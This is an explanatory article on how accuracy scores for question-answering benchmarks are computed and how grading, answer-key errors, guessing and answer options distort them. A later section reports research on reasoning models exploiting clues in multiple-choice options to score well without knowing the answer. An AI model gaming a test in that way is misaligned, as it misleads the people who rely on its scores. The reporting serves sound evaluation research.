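# Accuracy scores on question-answering benchmarks and what a single percentage hides

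## What an accuracy score is and how it is computed

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. Researchers usually test what a model can do with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers that they can give to different models. The public mostly sees the result as a single percentage, the accuracy score, which is the share of questions the model answered correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and independent testers use them to rank models.

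Five benchmarks come up repeatedly. The oldest is MMLU, described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them form the test set. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it keeps only questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and that most skilled non-experts got wrong.

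Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out once older tests had become too easy for models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam*, with 2,500 questions at the edge of expert academic knowledge, about a quarter of them multiple choice and the rest short answer. The benchmark also appeared in *Nature* in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which notes that models now score above 90% on MMLU. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, describes HLE-Diamond as a cleaned and updated version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) presented in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that should be indisputable.

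### What someone has to settle first

An accuracy score is easy to calculate. Most of the problems with it come from decisions people make before the calculation.

The test set is the fixed collection of questions used to compute the score. If the questions change, it is a different test, even if it keeps its name. When Artificial Analysis cut its knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, from 6,000 questions to 3,000, it removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

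The answer key holds the reference answers. For SimpleQA, one human annotator wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it without seeing the first one's answer, and only questions on which the two agreed were kept. The grader is the rule, program or language model that checks a response against the key and marks it correct or incorrect. The question format is the form an answer must take, which can be one option out of four, several options at once, or a short answer in the model's own words.

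The protocol is everything a tester holds fixed apart from the model. It includes the grader, the version of the questions, the wording of the prompt (the text the model receives), any tools such as web search, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, uses "protocol" in much the same broad sense in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance calls a question a "test item" and one attempt at it a "trial".

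For example, to score a model on HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis asks it each of the 1,000 questions once, without tools. It instructs the model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence figure for each question. The temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, is 0 for models that answer straight away and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the developer recommends another value. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then marks each answer using the benchmark's official marking instructions.

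Any of these choices can shift the result. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the largest version of GPT-3, a 2020 model, on MMLU, it scored 43.9% with up to five solved examples before each question and about 37.7% with none. The model and the subject matter were the same, so the difference of about six points came from the prompt.

### From one question to a total

One of SimpleQA's questions asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The tester sends the question to the model, and the model writes a response. A grader, here a language model with written instructions, then receives the response and the reference answer.

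If the response is "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game", the grader marks it correct, and the question counts as 1. If the response names Virgil van Dijk, or hedges by naming both men, the grader marks it incorrect, and the question counts as 0. SimpleQA has a third mark, "not attempted", for responses such as "I don't know". This mark also counts as 0 in an accuracy score.

The tester does this 4,326 times and adds up. Number the questions from 1 to n, and let xᵢ be 1 if the grader marks the answer to question i correct and 0 if not. The accuracy A is then

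A = (1/n) Σ xᵢ

where the sum runs over all n questions. Wei and colleagues call this figure "overall correct". For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, it came to 38.2%, which means about 1,650 correct marks out of 4,326. The Weghorst question on its own could have moved that total by 0.02 of a percentage point. On GPQA Diamond, with its 198 questions, a single mark is worth half a point.

Every question has the same weight, 1/n, however hard or important, and a nearly right answer earns nothing. The denominator, n, is the number of questions asked, not the number answered. Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 come with an image. Artificial Analysis gives models that cannot take images only the text of those questions, and still divides by 1,000. A tester who left out the 272 would be computing accuracy on a smaller test set, which may be reasonable but is a different measurement.

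### Several runs of the same test

A model may answer the same question differently on a second try, because most protocols leave some chance in the choice of words. Testers therefore often run the whole test several times. With r runs, and xᵢⱼ for the mark on question i in run j, the score becomes

A = (1/(n × r)) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

This is pass@1, the model's accuracy with one attempt per question, averaged over all runs. The 1 means that each mark depends on a single attempt. A question that the model gets right in 12 of 16 runs contributes three quarters of a mark to the average, rather than a full mark for being right at least once. If every question gets the same number of runs, averaging over runs first or over questions first gives the same result.

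The number of runs varies widely. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public record of benchmark results, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, so one percentage is based on 3,168 marks. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond once.

Averaging over runs also hides how consistently a model answers each question. Suppose one model gets the same 70 questions out of 100 right in every run and the other 30 wrong, while a second model gets each of the 100 questions right in seven runs out of ten. Both have a pass@1 of 70%, but the difference matters to a user who needs a dependable answer to a particular question.

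Real results show milder versions of this. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) covers the statistics of benchmarks for NIST, the US standards institute. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares two sets of reasoning puzzles on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set asks about small tables of data, the other about whether a logical argument is valid. The models' results varied more between attempts at the same question on the logic puzzles, and more between questions on the table puzzles.

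### A test of one hundred questions

To illustrate these effects, suppose two models, A and B, each take a 100-question test once under the same protocol. Sixty questions are multiple choice, with four options and one right answer, and the other 40 ask for a short answer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions right (of 60) | 54 | 42 |
| Short-answer questions right (of 40) | 16 | 28 |
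| All questions right (of 100) | 70 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The formula gives (54 + 16)/100 for model A and (42 + 28)/100 for model B, so they tie at 70% accuracy. Model A correctly answers 90% of the four-option questions and 40% of the short-answer ones, while model B correctly answers 70% of each. A's lead on the four-option questions is harder to interpret because a guess there is right one time in four.

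Even the table doesn't show which questions each model got right. The tester has that record, called the question-level results, before adding up the scores, and it can't be recovered from the total. Of the 60 four-option questions, A got 54 right and B got 42, so A must have got at least 12 right that B got wrong. Of the 40 short-answer questions, B got 28 right and A got 16, so B must have got at least 12 right that A got wrong. One model was therefore right and the other wrong on at least 24 of the 100 questions, and the true number could be as high as 60.

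### What the percentage estimates

The 70% estimates the chance that the same grader marks model A's answer correct when the model is asked a random question from the test set once, under the same protocol.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model earns a correct mark on question i under the protocol. The score estimates the average of the pᵢ over the n questions, and each xᵢ is the result of a single trial with probability pᵢ of success. If the model always answers in the same way, every pᵢ is either 0 or 1 and a single run gives the average exactly. Otherwise, the score varies around the average from run to run, and taking the mean score over more runs tends to give a closer estimate.

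NIST distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. People who quote a benchmark score usually have the broader claim in mind. The same percentage can estimate either, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because it has to account for chance in which questions were included. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

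Treating the score as an estimate of accuracy on a wider set of questions also requires defining that set. GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are what remained of 448 after a filter that favoured questions experts get right and people outside the field get wrong. At best, they represent other questions that would pass the same filter, not graduate-level science as a whole.

GPT-4o's score of 38% on SimpleQA means that it answered 38% of the test's questions correctly, not that it knew 38% of the facts in the world. People most often misread an accuracy score by taking it as the share of a subject that the model knows. There is no list of all the facts in a subject from which to calculate that share, and test questions are not a random sample of those facts. SimpleQA's annotators looked at four responses to each question from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if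 at least one response was wrong. This excluded facts that these models reliably knew. The Decoder (2024), a news site, had to correct its article on SimpleQA to say that the low percentages describe performance on particularly difficult questions, not a general ability to answer correctly.

Guessing can also make an accuracy score overstate what a model knows. GPT-3's lowest MMLU score in any subject was 26%, in college chemistry. Picking letters at random gives 25%, so that score isn't evidence that GPT-3 knew a quarter of the subject.

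Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, ten points below chance, and attributed this to formatting. The grader accepts only the word "Answer" followed by a letter, so a correct answer in any other format earns no points. The testing protocol can also affect a strong model's score. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch AI got a mean of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects different evaluation settings but cannot say which, because testers often do not publish their prompt and temperature. The model's knowledge of science presumably did not change between the two tests, so it is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap.

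The percentage can still be useful. The International Network's guidance uses the term "measurement construct" for what a tester wants to know about, such as a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. An accuracy score is evidence about that ability, and the quality of the evidence depends on every step in measuring the ability.

The next sections cover these parts roughly in the order they enter the computation. They begin with how a single answer is marked, then cover the question format and what guessing adds, the mix of questions and the averaging rule, difficulty, and how wrong and blank answers are treated. Later sections cover sampling error, comparisons between scores from different protocols, and when one number is enough.

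## How a single answer is marked right or wrong

A grader compares each response with the answer key and marks it 1 if it is right or 0 if it is wrong. This is simplest for multiple-choice questions, where the key is a single letter. Short answers are harder to mark because a model can word the same correct answer in many ways.

### Marking multiple-choice questions

A tester can mark a multiple-choice question without having the model write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word. The tester gives the model the question and its options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D coming next. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. Hendrycks and colleagues marked GPT-3 this way on MMLU.

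This method never misses an answer because of its formatting, but it compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 3%, the other letters 2% each, and the remaining 91% to words that would begin an explanation. The grader records B, although the model might have settled on a different letter after explaining. The method is therefore poorly suited to models that reason at length before they answer. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which developers don't always provide.

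The alternative is to let the model write a full response and extract the letter with a text pattern, for example the word "Answer" followed by a colon and one capital letter. Artificial Analysis does this on Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU. This method typically fails when a correct answer is in a form the pattern doesn't cover, which is how Yi-34B-Chat scored below chance on GPQA Diamond. A pattern can also extract the wrong letter. If it takes the first match, a response that opens with "Answer: B seems likely" but later concludes C is counted as B.

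A second prompt can prevent some of these errors. Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, first had each model solve a question from Tel Aviv University's exams. They then sent the solution back and asked for only the final answer, as a number. This let them mark the multiple-choice questions by exact matching.

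### Matching the words of a short answer

Exact match also works for some short answers. A program normalises the response and the reference answer, usually by converting both to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". If the two strings are then identical, it marks the response correct. "The Netherlands." matches "netherlands", but "Holland" doesn't. Normalisation can also create false matches, since a program that strips punctuation turns 1.5 into 15.

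SQuAD, a reading test that Stanford researchers released in 2016, added a measure with partial credit. Its questions are about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. People often select slightly longer or shorter stretches for the same answer, so SQuAD gives credit for shared words. Precision, P, is the share of the response's words that are in the reference answer. Recall, R, is the share of the reference answer's words that are in the response. The credit is

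F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Wout Weghorst", the response "Weghorst" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The response "not Wout Weghorst" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.80. The wrong answer scores higher because F1 counts matching words and ignores their combined meaning. This problem was small when models copied their answers from a passage, but it has grown now that they write their own.

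Gabay and colleagues tried to mark exam questions that ask for a short answer, such as how fast a program runs, by matching words. Computer scientists can write the same answer as "O(n)" or "linear time", both of which mean that the running time grows no faster than in proportion to the size of the input, n. Exact match failed on answers like these. Checking whether the response contained the reference answer, or the other way round, also gave poor results, so they marked half of the responses by hand.

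Suppose one of these questions asks for the worst-case time to find the largest of n unsorted numbers, and the correct answer in the key is "O(n)".

| Response | Exact match | One text contains the other | Word overlap (F1) | Someone who knows the notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(n) | correct | correct | 1.00 | correct |
| linear time | incorrect | incorrect | 0.00 | correct |
| O(n) usually, O(n²) at worst | incorrect | correct | 0.33 | incorrect |

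All three automatic graders reject the correct answer "linear time". The grader that checks whether the response contains the answer key also accepts the last answer, which is wrong about the worst case.

Errors like these don't affect all models equally, because some models happen to phrase their answers more like the key. In the 100-question test from the previous section, model B got 28 short answers right and model A got 16. If 7 of B's correct answers used different words from the key and none of A's did, exact match would lower B's score from 70% to 63% and leave A's at 70%, even though both models answered 70 questions correctly.

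### Checking numbers and formulas

For mathematical answers, a grader can compare values rather than characters, so that it accepts 1/2, 2/4 and 0.5 as the same answer. It converts the response and the reference answer into mathematical objects and checks whether they are equal or, for decimals, whether they differ by less than a set tolerance.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a formula in SymPy, a software library for algebra. The grader therefore doesn't have to find the answer in a page of prose. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing one earns nothing.

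A marking program that expects a formula may not be able to convert an answer like "linear time" into one. A loose tolerance accepts a wrong method's result if it is close to the right number, while a tight one rejects a correct answer that was rounded differently. For some classes of formulas, including those with sines and absolute values, no program can decide in every case whether two are equal.

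The grader's code can also contain mistakes. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one from January 2026. Five models, all versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, had solved one of the 48 private problems, worth about two percentage points, but the grader marked their answers wrong. Epoch AI had kept the answers, so it could mark them again without rerunning the models.

### Using a language model as the grader

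Many short-answer benchmarks now use a language model as the grader because it can recognise that "linear time" and O(n) mean the same thing. Using a model as the grader also allows benchmarks to ask multiple-choice questions without showing the options.

HLE's official judging procedure, which Artificial Analysis follows on HLE-Diamond, is a current example. The judge receives the question, the model's whole response and the reference answer. It then goes through these steps:

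1. It copies out the final answer from the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one.
2. It explains whether that answer differs from the reference answer in any way that matters.
3. It writes "yes" if the two match, or if a numerical answer is within a small margin of error. Any inconsistency or ambiguity means "no".
4. It copies out the confidence figure that the model gave, or 100 if the model gave none.

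The judge's instructions are not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer. It therefore doesn't need to be able to answer HLE's difficult questions, and it can't overrule the answer key, even when the key is wrong.

Other benchmarks use more grading categories. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis has the same judge sort answers into correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted, and only the correct ones count towards accuracy. On AA-AnalystAgent, its test of data analysis, a language model marks the answer, and a numerical check can override that mark.

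A language-model grader can make mistakes, and it may favour answers from its own family of models. To reduce that bias on AA-Briefcase, where models write business documents, Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different developers. Comparing a short answer with a reference depends much less on taste than judging a business report does, and HLE-Diamond uses a single judge.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compares marking by language models with marking by humans. It covers 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to HLE physics questions. Physicists assessed 174 of them, and two language models separately assessed all 237 by debating each one. The physicists and the language models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was correct. In a pilot with 18 solutions, pairs of human assessors agreed 93% of the time.

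When grading physics answers, language models seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The grading here was more careful than having a single judge read each answer once, so an ordinary grader may do worse. Even at 95.6% agreement, changing the grader could move a score by up to about four points, although disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel.

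### Errors in the answer key

Every method so far assumes that the reference answer is right. For hard benchmarks, several audits have found that it often isn't.

Yeadon and colleagues started from the 228 HLE questions in physics and related fields. They kept those with a short exact answer and no image, then removed questions that only tested recall. They reviewed the remaining 99 closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They reported these to HLE's organisers.

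Other questions have more than one defensible answer. One is about how many times a material can bear a load before it fails, and the answer depends on a conventional figure for the maximum number of cycles. The answer key uses 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

The estimates are higher in biology and chemistry. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI analysis to compare HLE's answers with published research. It found about 29% of them wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. HLE's organisers later checked questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves. They estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 18% of them, or 25% under a looser definition closer to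 FutureHouse's.

Part of the explanation is how the benchmark was built. The expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and were not required to check the answer fully. The organisers also rejected questions that leading models could already answer. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes that filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, to find cases where their answers strongly conflicted with the key. In-house experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts chose or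 combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them.

Some of these 1,143 questions only had a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect the score, but many had a plainly wrong answer in the key. One was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to say how often the target accepts the draft's words if the same model plays both parts. In theory, the answer is "always", but the key gave "less than always" because the chip may use different computing routines for the two parts, with slightly different results.

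Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and revised versions, using only questions without images. The right half of the table covers just the questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
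| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The models gained about 8 to 12 points without being changed. These gains may be somewhat too large, because models helped find the suspect questions and propose repairs, and the new key may therefore favour the answers that models tend to give.

Epoch AI found an even higher error rate in FrontierMath. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and another 12 removed, 42% in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable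 5 scored highest, with 87% on the main set and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems.

Scores for one model before and after the correction are harder to find. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article based partly on a secondary leaderboard, reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5%, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That is 17 of 48 private problems before and about 30 of 41 after. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. For the corrections to explain nearly all of the rise, GPT-5.5 would have had to miss all 12 in their faulty form and solve all 12 once they were fixed. Some of the rise probably comes from other differences between the two runs.

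In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 73 multiple-choice statistics questions to 15 models and checked by hand each question that no model or only one had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys, both in the same high-school exam. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image, or referred to an earlier question that the models couldn't see. This kind of check takes little work, but it misses any wrong key that two or more models happen to match.

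### What key errors do to a score

A model that answers every question correctly still loses marks where the reference answer is wrong. If 16% of the reference answers are wrong, as in the physics review, it scores 84%. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tier 4. If each of those errors caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would have scored 62% on that version, well below the 88% that Claude Fable 5 scored on the corrected set.

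A model can get past the ceiling only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. Let a be its accuracy on the questions with a sound key, and m the share of the faulty questions on which it matches the wrong answer. Its score is then

A = (1 − e)a + em

As the share of questions with wrong answer keys grows, differences in accuracy between models count for less, because they raise or lower the score only on questions with correct keys. Among high-scoring models, the questions with wrong keys can decide which one leads. Suppose a 100-question test has 10 wrong keys. Model C answers all 100 questions correctly and scores 90%. Model D answers only 86 of the 90 correctly keyed questions right but matches the wrong key on 6 of the others, so it scores 92% and beats the more accurate model. D may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions, or it may have seen the published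 answers in training.

The distortion was milder in Zhai and colleagues' results. On the full set, the correction left the models in the same order but cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from seven points to five. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first among the four models in the table. An uncorrected benchmark can still separate a strong model from a weak one, but a lead of a few points is much less informative when a tenth or more of the answer key is wrong.

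### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even with a perfect answer key, marking only the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound. Yeadon and colleagues checked the final answer in each of their 237 solutions, using a corrected key where necessary, and looked for the first false step. The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions and right in 154. They found an error in the steps leading to 24 of the correct answers, or about one in six.

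Most of those errors were harmless. In eight solutions, the model made the error while exploring an approach or corrected it before the end. Seven errors were in side remarks, and another seven were slips in calculation or algebra that didn't change the requested answer. Only two solutions had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer.

One of the two was about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. That is the wrong quantity, but the answer was right because the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency as well. In the other, the model had to count how many values lie below 14. It wrongly treated two of them as equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but the count was still correct because both are below 14.

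Two lucky answers out of 154 correct ones would hardly change an accuracy score. But this figure doesn't represent benchmarks in general. Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, so lucky answers are probably more common on tests that include such questions. The count of 24 is also uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

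Marking the reasoning as well would be much harder to do reliably. When the physicists and the language models both found an error in a solution, they agreed on which step was the first false one only 51% of the time.

Giving a grader the reference answer doesn't solve this problem. Yeadon and colleagues had eight other language models look for errors in the solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions a model flagged and the share of sound ones it passed. Guessing would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.64 without the reference answer and 0.80 with it. But a rule that flags every solution whose final answer differs from the reference would have scored 0.89, while missing all 24 solutions that had the right answer despite an error. The reference answer helped the models catch solutions with wrong final answers, but there was no sign that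 it helped them with those 24.

The models also relied on the reference answer when it was false. Yeadon and colleagues tested seven of them again, replacing the true reference with the solution's own wrong answer. The share of flawed solutions that the models flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to well below the level without any reference. When a sound solution came with a false reference that contradicted it, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In most of the newly flagged cases, the model marked an error in the middle of the reasoning where there was none.

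## Multiple choice, short answer and what guessing adds

A model that knows nothing about a subject can score about 25% on a four-option test by picking letters at random. The accuracy expected from random guessing is called the chance level, and it is 1/k for a question with k options and one right answer. On a short-answer question the chance level is close to zero, because a random answer almost never matches the key. A score of 40% is therefore more impressive on a short-answer test than on a four-option one. A test that mixes the two formats combines both kinds of marks in one score, even though the multiple-choice marks are easier to get by luck.

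### The know-or-guess model

The simplest way to separate knowledge from luck is to suppose that a test taker either knows the answer to a question or picks an option at random. Let κ (the Greek letter kappa) be the share of questions it knows. It gets all of these right, plus 1/k of the rest, so its expected accuracy is

p = κ + (1 − κ)/k

Solving for κ gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

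The chance-corrected score is 0 at chance level, 1 for a perfect score and negative below chance. GPT-3's 43.9% on the four-option MMLU becomes 0.25.

In the 100-question test from the first section, model A got 54 of the 60 four-option questions right, or 90%. The formula gives (0.90 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.867, or 52 of the 60 questions. By this estimate, A knew 52 answers, guessed the other 8 and got 2 of those right. Model B got 42 right, which implies it knew 36, guessed 24 and got 6 of those right.

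| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions right (of 60) | 54 | 42 |
| Of these, known | 52 | 36 |
| Of these, lucky guesses | 2 | 6 |
| Short-answer questions right (of 40) | 16 | 28 |
| Corrected total (of 100) | 68 | 64 |

The correction turns the tie at 70% into 68% for A and 64% for B. A comes out ahead even though more of its score comes from multiple choice, because lucky guesses come from multiple-choice questions a model doesn't know, and B had three times as many of those. The calculation assumes average luck, and with so few guesses a four-point lead could easily be chance.

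Subtracting 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer gives the same correction. With four options that is a third of a mark, so A loses 2 marks for its 6 wrong answers and B loses 6 for its 18. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, uses this rule to compute its "normalized accuracy".

If all the questions have the same number of options and every model answers all of them, the correction can't change the ranking. It only stretches the scale, so a three-point lead on a four-option test becomes a four-point lead. The correction matters more when the number of options varies, so *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it question by question. The university exams that Gabay and colleagues used also varied in their number of options. Two small models, Mathstral and a version of LLaMA, scored 22% and 31% on the multiple-choice questions,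 and neither result was significantly better than guessing.

### Partial knowledge and tempting wrong answers

The know-or-guess model doesn't account for a test taker who knows something about a question but not enough to answer it. Suppose a language model knows the answers to 36 of the 60 four-option questions. Its score after applying the formula depends on how it handles the other 24.

| On the other 24 questions, the model... | Expected right (of 60) | Known, according to the formula |
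|---|---|---|
| picks among all four options at random | 42 | 36 |
| rules out two options and picks between the others | 48 | 44 |
| always falls for a plausible wrong option | 36 | 28 |

The formula is correct in the first case, eight too high in the second and eight too low in the third.

The third case is realistic because people who write tests try to make the wrong options tempting. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on practice questions about Scrum, a framework for organising software teams. One true-or-false question says that the Product Owner, who manages the team's list of work, is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. The answer is "false" because the official guide gives that responsibility to the whole team, although people in the industry often describe it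 as the Product Owner's. All three models answered "true" under every prompt, whereas guessing would have been right half the time.

Answer options can even mislead a model that would answer correctly without them. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of how well models understand long recordings, all five models correctly answered one question about the gist of a recording in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the options.

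More often, though, models do better with options than the know-or-guess model predicts. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. They took each model's accuracy without options as κ and calculated the accuracy it would reach with random guessing, which is 0.75κ + 0.25 for four options. Nearly every model scored higher than this when given the options. OpenAI's o3 answered 77% correctly without options, which predicts 83% with them. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options.

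Some of this excess may come from marking errors, because the fixed program that checked the free answers may have rejected correct ones. But models with more than about 50 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers) gained 30 to 40 points from seeing the options, which seems too much for marking errors and random guesses to explain.

### How options give the answer away

Answer options can help a model by showing it that its answer is wrong. If it calculates a value that isn't listed, it can try again or choose the nearest option. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares the same problems with the options shown and hidden. Models often calculated the same wrong value both times, but got the question right when they could choose the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of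 the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, so most of the benefit came from something else.

The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. One question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands in a reversible process. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. It is the only one of the ten options without the unit "J/K", so a test taker could pick it without knowing any physics. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, still answered incorrectly. It calculated the change for the gas alone, 2.88 J/K, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

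That example comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), who measured how common such clues are in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question, then tested it on questions not used in training. The last column below applies the chance correction to their results.

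| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro added wrong options to make guessing harder, which lowered the chance level from 25% to 10%. But the trained model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote the added options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell apart from the right answer.

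These results show that the clues exist, but an ordinary model may not rely on them when it can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Raman and colleagues also didn't train their models for the task, and they found MMLU-Pro's options less revealing than MMLU's for nearly all the non-reasoning models.

A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may be reasoning rather than exploiting superficial clues. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 written explanations from three of the models. In some, the model relied on superficial clues, but in others it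 recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the missing question. When a model guessed the question and chose the right option on ARC, its guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong option. The models may have seen some of these questions in training, and a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

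Better options can remove a superficial clue. One ARC question asks which item would best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

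### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues argue instead for what they call answer matching. The model sees only the question, and a second language model marks its response against the reference answer, as HLE's judge does. Their contribution was to measure how well the method agrees with careful marking, compared with multiple choice and other alternatives.

They measured agreement with Scott's π, which allows for agreement by chance. If Pₒ is the share of responses on which two methods agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

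π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

This is the chance correction again, with Pₑ in place of 1/k. It is needed because, if a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks every answer correct would agree with the truth 70% of the time.

The comparison began with the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, because a program can check those answers reliably. The table shows how well each method's marks for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the program's marks.

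| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the response without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| The option whose text the tested model finds most probable | 0.07 |

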